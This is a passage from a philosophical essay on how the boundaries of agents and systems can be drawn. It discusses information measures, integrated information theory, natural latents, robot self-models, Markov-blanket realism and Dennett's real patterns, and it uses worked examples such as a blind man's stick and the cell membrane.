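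Autonomy alone also cannot fix the boundary. Adding a stone, c, that sits in one of two positions and never moves raises the pair's autonomy in the first row from 2 bits to 3, although the stone has nothing to do with the cells. Krakauer and colleagues prove that adding variables can never lower autonomy. The stone is excluded only because the pair's non-closure is already zero, so adding the stone cannot lower it. But they also describe the individual as the largest set that gains no predictive power from further additions, which would include the stone.

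The search also takes a lot of computation. *A coarse-graining account of individuality* points out that n variables allow 2ⁿ − 2 ways to divide system from environment, which is more than a million for twenty variables. The answer is also limited to the variables on the list. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to groups of species, using a model that records only their populations, so the "environment" of a group includes the other species but not soil or weather.

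Informational closure can also help to choose the grain, or level of detail, of a description. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas and colleagues (2024) ask when a large-scale description is self-contained, in the way that someone can understand a program without knowing about electrons. *Emergence* (2025) paraphrases their definitions. A description is informationally closed if finer detail would not help to predict its future. It is causally closed if someone can control the system at that level without knowing the finer detail. Rosas and colleagues proved that the two properties are equivalent.

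For example, suppose a counter runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0. An observer who records only whether the number is odd or even can always predict the next record, so this description is closed. Another observer records only whether the number is low (0 or 1) or high (2 or 3). After "low", the next record is low if the number was 0 and high if it was 1, so knowing the exact number would give this observer one more bit about the next record. The observer can choose this description but can't make it closed. Closure rules out some descriptions without selecting a single one, since the full list of four numbers is also closed, as is a description that lumps all four together.

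Rosas and colleagues introduced causal blankets in 2020, which apply only after someone has divided a process into two parts. They proved that every such division, however odd, has a causal blanket. How useful it is to describe the two parts as perceiving and acting on each other depends on how strongly the division integrates information. One theory of consciousness also uses integration to choose the division.

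### The set with the most cause–effect power

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information theory in 2004. It starts from a set of units and the probability that each unit will be on or off after every possible state of the others. One imagines cutting a candidate set in two by replacing the influence across the cut with noise, and measures how much this changes what the set's present state implies about its past and future. The integrated information, φ, is the smallest such change across all possible cuts.

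The theory's exclusion rule then compares all overlapping sets, at every grain in space and time, and only the one with the highest φ exists as a conscious whole. *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* presents the theory as a way to quantify agency, so the rule could also be used to find an agent's boundary.

The two cells that swap values, a and b, have a positive φ as a pair because any cut between them destroys an influence. If we add a cell d that copies a but affects nothing, a set that includes d has a φ of zero, because cutting off d's influence on the pair destroys nothing. The stone is excluded for the same reason. The theory also avoids the problem in the third row of the table, because it considers what the cells would do in every state, not how often the states occurred. It also ranks time grains, so it gives a definite answer about whether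 to use one step or two, which the individuality measures do not.

Erik Hoel, working with Tononi and Larissa Albantakis, showed in 2013 that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power than a detailed one. They used a simpler measure called effective information, which is how much information the state an experimenter puts a system into gives about its next state, when he uses all states equally often. Suppose a system has eight states. From any of the first seven it jumps at random to one of those seven, and in the eighth it stays put. The effective information is 0.54 bits. If the observer treats the first seven as one state, there are two states, each of which always leads to itself, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. The coarser description scores higher on this measure, and the observer does not seem to have chosen it.

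But the experimenter has also changed how often he puts the system into each state. He puts it into the eighth state one time in eight when his list has eight states, and half the time when it has two. If he puts the system into the eighth state half the time at the fine grain and divides the other half evenly among the other seven, he gets exactly 1 bit there too. The advantage of the coarse grain comes from weighting all listed states equally, so the result again depends on which states he lists. The same worry applies to any measure that uses this equal weighting, as φ does in its usual versions.

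Nobody can apply the exclusion rule in full to a real organism, because there are too many subsets to check. A set of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, which makes about 8 × 10⁹⁰ subsets, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe. This count doesn't include the possible cuts or coarser grains.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that some very simple devices, such as a large enough grid of identical logic gates, would have more integrated information than a human brain. Tononi accepted this and held that such a grid could be conscious. The rule also allows sudden jumps. If engineers gradually strengthened the connections between two people's brains, the joint system could at some point have a slightly higher φ than either brain, and the theory implies that one conscious whole would then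 replace two. A critic can see this as absurd, but a defender can reply that a theory on which existence is all or nothing has to put the change somewhere.

A more basic problem with using φ to find an agent's boundary is that the set with the highest φ in a person is probably part of the cortex, without the eyes, the spinal cord or the hands. That may be the right answer about consciousness, but most people would not accept it as the boundary between the blind man and the street.

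### Variables that two observers can translate

Another approach is to look for quantities that different observers must share, rather than for one boundary set by the system. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two observers, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when Alice can be sure that the value of her variable could be worked out from the value of Bob's, whichever variable he uses.

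Alice's hidden variable has to meet two conditions:

- Mediation: the variable screens X₁ from X₂, as a Markov blanket would. Bob's variable must do this too.
- Redundancy: anyone can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is one example. Two separate chunks of the gas have almost exactly the same temperature, so measuring either one is enough to find it. Once someone knows the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no information about the other.

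These conditions are sufficient because any variable that screens X₁ and X₂ from each other must carry all the information they share. A natural latent consists entirely of that shared information, so Bob's variable must contain it, whichever one he chooses. The conditions are also necessary. Bob could choose X₁ itself, since X₁ screens itself from X₂, or he could choose X₂, so Alice's variable has to be computable from each of them.

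The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, records the winner (the side that came up more often), and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Beforehand, she considers every possible bias equally likely. If the coin isn't close to fair, both batches have the same winner, and on average the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the winner of the first. By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winner.

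Wentworth and Lorell write about concepts in general, not the boundaries of agents, but we can use their conditions to test a blanket. In the Gaussian example, the pressure on the man's palm screens the ground from his estimate, so it is a mediator. It is not redundant, because knowing only the estimate leaves a variance of 0.36 in the pressure. So the pressure is not a natural latent, and Alice has no guarantee that an observer who uses another mediator could recover it. The force at the tip and the signal in the nerve are also mediators, but because of the noise between the links, none of the three determines the others.

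If the chain had no noise, each of the three links would determine the other two. Observers who placed the man's boundary at different links could then translate perfectly between their descriptions, and the boundary would carry the same information wherever they put it. They would still disagree about whether the stick was inside, because a natural latent determines what information the two sides share but not where the boundary between them lies.

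Natural latents may work better for deciding whether something is the same agent over time. Wentworth and Lorell consider a system in which one part of the state almost never changes over some period, while the rest gets thoroughly mixed. The unchanging part is then approximately a natural latent between the beginning and the end. For a person, this might include her blood type and the scar on her knee. A stone also has such a part, so having one isn't enough to distinguish an agent.

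Alice and Bob also have to agree on what they observe, on its probabilities and on how to split it into two parts, X₁ and X₂. The split affects the guarantee. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables, because the error bound is much worse if each roll is a separate observable. Many choices of X₁ and X₂ have no interesting natural latent.

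### A boundary that the system represents

So far, someone outside the system has run the test. But some systems contain a description of their own boundary and act on it. Second-order cybernetics, which developed alongside autopoiesis, studies observers as well as what they observe. *Genealogies of organizational closure* says that it presents the observer mathematically, through the emergence of self-referential processes. If a system is its own observer, perhaps its boundary doesn't depend on an outside one.

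Suppose a delivery robot has a list of parts to protect, consisting of its wheels, casing and arm. When it picks up a long pole, its software adds the pole to the list, and the robot takes corners more widely to keep the pole from hitting the wall. An outsider who drew the robot's boundary at its casing would predict the wrong path around the corner. If an engineer deletes the pole from the list, the robot starts to knock it against door frames. This is the same experiment as moving the marker on the map of Ismael's ship, which makes the ship turn.

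Such a list can contain errors that the robot cannot detect. The human equivalent is the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter hides a volunteer's hand, places a rubber one in view, and strokes both at the same time. Many volunteers feel the touch on the rubber hand and say it seems to be their own. People who have lost a limb often still feel it. It would be strange to conclude that the rubber hand is part of the volunteer, or that a missing limb is still part of the person who lost it.

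Bruineberg and colleagues likewise hold that any blankets in an organism's own model belong to the model, not to the world. On this view, the robot is another observer, with a limited list of variables and a particular grain, and it can leave out something important. If its software has no variable for the battery, the battery is missing from its self-model, even though the robot stops working without it.

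Changing the robot's own list of its parts changes its behaviour, whereas an engineer can redraw the boundary on paper without affecting the robot. The robot's behaviour can also make the list more accurate, because a pole that the robot protects is likely to last as long as the rest of it. The robot's use of a particular boundary is therefore a fact about the robot, which anyone can check by editing the list, but it does not follow that the robot really ends there.

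A system can also use more than one edge. The robot may have a second list, for self-repair, that includes the battery and leaves out the pole. Which edge the robot represents then depends on the task, much as Bateson's blind man has one boundary when he walks and another when he eats lunch. A glider has a boundary in Beer's sense but no list, so a self-model cannot be what gives simple systems an edge.

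### What each proposal needs

| Proposal | What someone has to supply | What the system then determines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-production | Components, the rules by which they produce one another, and a rule for when a disrupted system is still the same | Which components form closed networks |
| Information measures | Variables and a time step; for causal blankets, also a division into two parts | Which sets or grains predict their own future |
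| Integrated information | Units, their states, and how each unit responds to every state of the others | The set and grain with the highest φ |
| Natural latents | Two observables and agreed probabilities for them | Hidden variables that any two observers can translate |
| Self-model | A way to recognise the representation inside the system | The edge that the system acts on, for a given task |

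The first four approaches require a list of variables at the start. The fifth requires a shorter list, because the experimenter only has to find the part of the system that holds the representation, and can then test that choice by editing the part. Integrated information theory leaves the least to choose once the list exists, but it is also the hardest to compute.

In the Game of Life, the list of components is not in dispute, because the rules apply only to cells. This is a large part of why Beer can derive a glider's boundary so exactly. Physics may also have a final list of components, but a human cell contains roughly 10¹⁴ atoms, and nobody can run these procedures on them one by one. Researchers instead choose which variables to start from, such as neurons, chemical concentrations or counts of animals.

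## Does dependence on a frame make a boundary less real?

An outside observer looking for a system's boundary starts with variables that someone chose. If a different choice would have moved the boundary, one may suspect that the boundary isn't a feature of the system itself.

### The boundary as part of the map

Instrumentalists share the suspicion. They treat scientific models as tools for predicting and organising observations, and a tool can work even if its parts stand for nothing. One instrumentalist, van Es (2020), separates the models that scientists use to understand organisms from the models that organisms might use to navigate the world in *Living models or life modelled?*. Kirchhoff, Kiverstein and Robertson disagree with him in *The Literalist Fallacy & the Free Energy Principle*, but quote his description of the generative model, a probability model of how hidden causes produce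 sensory data, as "merely a scientific construct that captures real statistical relations in the world". On his view, the organism's own behaviour lowers free energy.

The argument is strong when applied to boundaries. For example, a chain runs from the ground through the tip of the stick, the man's palm and a nerve to his estimate of firmness. The joint probabilities of those five variables predict everything anyone could observe about them, and adding that the man ends at his palm predicts nothing more.

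But the same argument removes more than boundaries. A complete record of water and rock would predict everything about a coast without mentioning a coastline. An instrumentalist can accept this and extend the view to all of science, which Bruineberg and colleagues call "fine so far as it goes". On that view, a boundary is no less real than an electron, and its dependence on a frame is irrelevant. Bruineberg and colleagues don't endorse this view and doubt that most scientists hold it. Colombo, in *Nothing but a useful tool?*, considers instrumentalism more contentious than they suggest.

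Andrews is cautious for a different reason. According to Kirchhoff and colleagues, Andrews regards the free energy principle as a "targetless" model, studied for its own sake like pure mathematics. Kirchhoff and colleagues reply that the principle does have a target, but a general one, just as a general model of sexual reproduction is about reproduction even though it doesn't describe wombats in particular.

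*On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022) presents the free energy principle as a theory of "inferences of inferences" to answer the charge that it confuses map and territory. On that view, organisms make maps too, so some maps are part of the territory. A scientist would still have to show that her map divides the world in the same place as the organism's.

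### A real boundary and an idealised model

Kirchhoff and colleagues accuse instrumentalists of a "literalist fallacy", inferring that a model is only a tool because nothing in the world literally has its properties. Their best example is the Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine that runs without loss. No real engine can match it, but engineers learn from it how efficient a real one could be. In the same way, a Markov blanket could approximately represent the edge of a cell even though nothing in the cell is a blanket. Kiverstein and Kirchhoff make this point in their commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues. Kiefer and Hohwy, in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*, also deny that using blankets for organisms' boundaries wrongly treats the blankets as real things.

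The accusation is partly unfair to Bruineberg and colleagues, who distinguish realists from literalists and say in a note that they accuse nobody of believing that the world consists of graphs. They ask realists for a mapping between model and world that is "privileged for principled reasons". Approximate truth does not single out such a mapping, because one model can be approximately true of a boundary at the palm and another of a boundary at the tip.

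Kirchhoff's later comparison with Galileo illustrates the kind of evidence that would help. In The Brains Blog's *Response to Karl Friston*, he uses the law of equal heights, by which a ball that rolls down one slope climbs the next to the height it started from. On a real track, friction stops the ball short. Polishing the track brings the ball closer to the predicted height, which is good evidence that the law idealises something about that ball.

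A boundary would pass a similar check if better descriptions placed it closer to where the simple model put it. The nearest cause of the man's estimate fails, because finer descriptions move it from the palm to a nerve and then towards the brain. The edge of a cell seems more likely to pass, since molecules cross the membrane much less freely than they move on either side of it, and finer measurements confirm this.

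Kirchhoff and colleagues concede, following the philosopher Ronald Giere, that anything resembles anything else in some way. A claim of similarity therefore has to specify the respects and the degree, and these choices become part of the frame. Williams, in *Markov blankets*, asks for an account of how a model's parts correspond to parts of a physical system, and allows that the correspondence may be messy. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, thinks the answer depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* recommends a continuum between the instrumental and the ontological reading instead of a sharp distinction. This is a sensible description of what people believe, but it leaves open where a particular boundary falls on the continuum.

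### More than one boundary

Pluralists think it is a mistake to demand a single boundary. They argue that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to supply one, and that relying on auxiliary assumptions to get a boundary does not make a theorist an instrumentalist.

Newton's law of gravitation does not specify how many planets there are or how heavy they are, so an astronomer has to supply masses and positions before she can predict an orbit. Nobody concludes that the masses are arbitrary or the planets fictional, because she can check her assumptions. Similarly, a biologist who studies how a cell feeds may start from different variables than one who studies how a tissue heals, and each can check whether the chosen variables predict anything.

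The parallel also means that pluralists need to explain how someone can be wrong about a boundary, since an astronomer can be wrong about a mass. Bruineberg and colleagues contrast a cell's membrane with the edge of one of five arbitrary parts of a cell. Conditional independence can hold at both edges, given suitable thresholds, so a modeller has to decide which is relevant. A pluralist who accepts every boundary that fits some frame cannot call the arbitrary part's edge a mistake.

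### What a boundary saves

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) faces the same problem with beliefs. He wants to call them real although nobody will find them in the brain as separate objects, and he illustrates this with pictures of 900 dots each. Every picture shows five black bars, with more random errors in some pictures than in others.

Sending a picture of bars dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the bars and then listing the exceptions usually takes fewer. If errors flip 1% of the dots, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. At 25% it takes about 730, and at 50% it takes all 900. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list of it, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". A pattern's existence therefore doesn't depend on anyone looking for it, although people choose which patterns to look for.

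This gives a pluralist a way to rank boundaries. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an observer divides a cell into five equal parts and the fluid around it into five more, and tracks molecules that are equally common in all ten. Between readings, a molecule stays on its side of the membrane 99% of the time, and it may move to any part of whichever side it ends up on. The observer draws a single line, treats all parts on the same side as alike, and tries to describe each molecule's next position as briefly as possible.

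| Where the observer draws the line | Bits per molecule per reading |
|---|---|
| Around everything | 3.32 |
| Around one fifth of the cell | 3.31 |
| Around the whole cell | 2.40 |

The membrane and the edge of the fifth both depend on the observer's choice of what to track. But the membrane saves 0.92 bits and the edge of the fifth saves 0.007, so the membrane is more than a hundred times as useful.

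James Ladyman and Don Ross built a general account of existence on Dennett's idea in their 2007 book *Every Thing Must Go*. Ladyman sums it up in Mindscape's *James Ladyman on Reality, Metaphysics, and Complexity* as "to be is to be a real pattern". They also require a real pattern to be counterfactually robust, meaning that it must hold in circumstances that have not arisen. *Structural Realism and Effective Ontology* describes how they combine this with the thesis that ontology is relative to scale, so one science can treat something as an individual while another, working at a different resolution, does not. For example, a cell is an individual for someone who measures in micrometres but does not appear in a climate scientist's data.

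On this view the boundary depends on a scale that any observer can adopt, not on who adopts it. This dependence is much weaker than critics of Markov blankets fear. But the view covers only part of the problem, because the man with the stick has two boundaries at the same scale.

The main objection to pattern realism is that patterns are too common. In *The Ontology of Patterns in Empirical Data* (2010), the philosopher James McAllister argues that no criterion separates the patterns that correspond to structures in the world from the rest, so all of them must count and the world must contain every possible structure. He later discussed this objection alongside Dennett's proposal. Under Dennett's measure, an observer who gives a picture its own name and transmits only the name saves no bits, because a general system would need names for all 2⁹⁰⁰ possible pictures. But the edge of the fifth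 still saves its 0.007 bits, so the measure ranks boundaries without excluding the bad ones.

### Is it like velocity?

Abel and colleagues' phrase "agent reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, his velocity relative to the track is 31 metres per second. If he weighs 70 kilograms, his kinetic energy is 35 joules in the train's frame and 33,635 joules in the track's. People don't doubt that he is moving just because his velocity and kinetic energy depend on the frame.

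Physicists can live with the difference because of a fixed rule,

velocity relative to the track = velocity relative to the train + velocity of the train.

The last term depends only on how the two frames are related, so anyone who knows it can convert either figure into the other without observing the passenger again. Some facts are the same in every frame, such as the difference between two passengers' velocities and whether they collide. At speeds close to that of light, a different rule converts between frames, and the speed of light is the same in every frame.

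Donald Davidson hoped that rival accounts of a person's beliefs were related like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which assign different numbers to the same temperature. Dennett rejects the analogy. He imagines two observers, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella in different ways. Each predicts most of what she does and treats the rest as noise, but their predictions sometimes differ, and Brown may expect a suicide that Jones does not. No formula converts one interpretation into the other. Dennett concludes that both patterns could be equally real, and that an observer would choose between them on practical grounds.

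Some boundaries do convert as neatly as temperatures. Dennett describes the glider in the Game of Life as five cells, while Beer counts 22. Adding the empty neighbours turns Dennett's glider into Beer's, and keeping only the cells that are on turns it back. This rule uses only the geometry of the grid, so they have no real dispute.

Boundaries that depend on control are harder to convert than velocities. The train's speed is enough to convert any passenger's velocity, but observers who disagree about whether the lamp is part of the man's self need further facts about the lamp. An observer who gives him one press may put the lamp outside his self, and another who gives him two presses with feedback may put it inside. If they know that each press fails one time in ten, independently of the last, each can work out where the other puts the lamp. Without that knowledge they can't, because a lamp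 that fails once might stay broken all evening, and then the second press would not help.

Patterns come closer to having an invariant. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently showed that the length of the shortest description of some data hardly depends on the language used. An observer can use a description in another language by adding a translation program to it, so the shortest descriptions in the two languages differ in length by at most the length of that program. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits and the observers have a million readings from the cell. The membrane saves about 920,000 bits, so both observers will find that it shortens the description. The edge of the fifth saves only about 7,000 bits, so they may disagree about it until they have more data.

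However, this theorem compares two languages for describing the same data. It doesn't apply if one observer records concentrations and the other voltages, and the choice of variables was the original problem. Other invariants in this area are facts about behaviour. In Jiang's example, what the program does and the reward it earns are the same wherever one draws the line between agent and environment, but these facts don't specify where that line is.

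A boundary can be real even if no rule converts it between frames. "The lamp is inside, given two presses and a threshold of 0.9 bits" is true for every observer, just as "31 metres per second relative to the track" is. Without such a rule, though, observers in different frames may be describing different facts rather than the same boundary. This favours pluralism over the view that a single boundary underlies all the frames.

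Finding a frame in which a boundary holds is also very easy. If the threshold is set at zero, the Moon is part of the man's self, and that statement is as objective as the one about the lamp. So whether a boundary holds in some frame matters less than what else the boundary does.

### Three tests

Biologists and engineers have ways to show that an edge is more than a line on a diagram, and three of these would apply to any proposed agent:

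- Does the boundary stay in roughly the same place in all the frames that predict well?
- Can someone change what happens by acting on the boundary?
- Would investigators who work independently arrive at it?

Dennett gives a reason for the intervention test in a footnote about a restaurant with a "Free Lunch" sign. The sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing its typeface affects the crowd less than changing what people can read in it. He takes such a predictive pattern to be a causal power, which an experimenter can confirm by varying the pattern.

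His remarks on perception give a reason for caution about the convergence test. People notice symmetry about a vertical axis at once but often miss it when the picture is tilted a few degrees. A hundred people may see the same edge only because their visual systems work the same way, so independent investigators need different instruments.

A chemist finds about thirty times as much potassium inside a typical mammalian cell as outside, an electrophysiologist finds a voltage across its surface, and a microscopist sees a thin layer there. They all locate the edge within the thickness of the membrane, which is under a thousandth of the width of the cell. Puncturing the membrane lets potassium out, and the cell dies if the hole doesn't close, whereas the edge of an imaginary fifth can't be punctured.

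The history of the cell membrane is a good example of different methods converging. In 1925, decades before microscopes could show the membrane, Evert Gorter and François Grendel extracted the fats from red blood cells, spread them on water in a layer one molecule thick, and found that they covered about twice the surface area of the cells. They inferred that the membrane was a double layer, and electron microscopy later supported this. They had underestimated both the amount of fat and the surface area of the cells, and the errors roughly cancelled. Because a single method can be right by luck, agreement among several is stronger evidence.

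The cell stands out less clearly as a unit if the observer records only voltage in heart muscle. Channels join neighbouring muscle cells, and electrical signals pass between them so easily that a whole sheet of cells can look like one unit. The membrane is therefore the edge in most good frames, but not all. These tests also do not show that the membrane is a Markov blanket, because Pearson found that thin outlines around his chemical spots screened poorly. Kirchhoff and colleagues could accept both results, since they need only a real boundary that a blanket represents approximately.

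A thermostat's boundary is more robust when drawn around the loop that connects the sensor, the decision and the heater than when drawn at the casing. In some systems, the box on the wall contains little more than a sensor, and a program on a distant server decides when to turn on the heating. An observer who draws the boundary at the casing can't predict when that will happen, but one who draws it around the loop can, whether the decision happens in the box or on the server.

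An investigator can also find out what the thermostat regulates by putting a hot-water bottle next to the sensor. The heating goes off while the room gets cold, so the thermostat regulates the temperature at the sensor. Someone who had never seen the manual could run the same test and get the same answer. Investigators would agree much less about which parts belong to the thermostat. An electrician may stop at the switch, and an engineer who wants to know how fast the room will warm up has to include the boiler. Kenton and colleagues include the designers when they look for an agent.

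The boundary of a man feeling his way with a stick depends on what an observer wants to predict. To predict whether he will step up at a kerb, the observer has to follow the signal from the tip of the stick, so the stick belongs inside the boundary. The boundary is his skin if the observer wants to predict whether a cut on his hand will become infected.

Interventions also support both answers. If someone secretly lengthened the stick by ten centimetres, the man would probably misjudge the next few kerbs, much as he would if his arm had grown. But if someone swapped it for an identical stick, almost nothing about him would change, and nobody could swap his hand so easily. Two researchers studying how he walks should both place his boundary at the tip of the stick, even if they use different instruments. A third studying his immune system would rightly place it elsewhere.

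Across a long list of predictions about the man, including his digestion, bleeding, infections and body temperature, the skin would be a useful boundary more often than the tip. That is a reason to call the skin the more robust boundary, but it depends on the list. Someone who wanted to predict only his journeys through the city would rank the tip first. The cell's boundary depends less on the list, because an observer has to keep track of what crosses the membrane whether the cell is feeding, poisoned or dividing.
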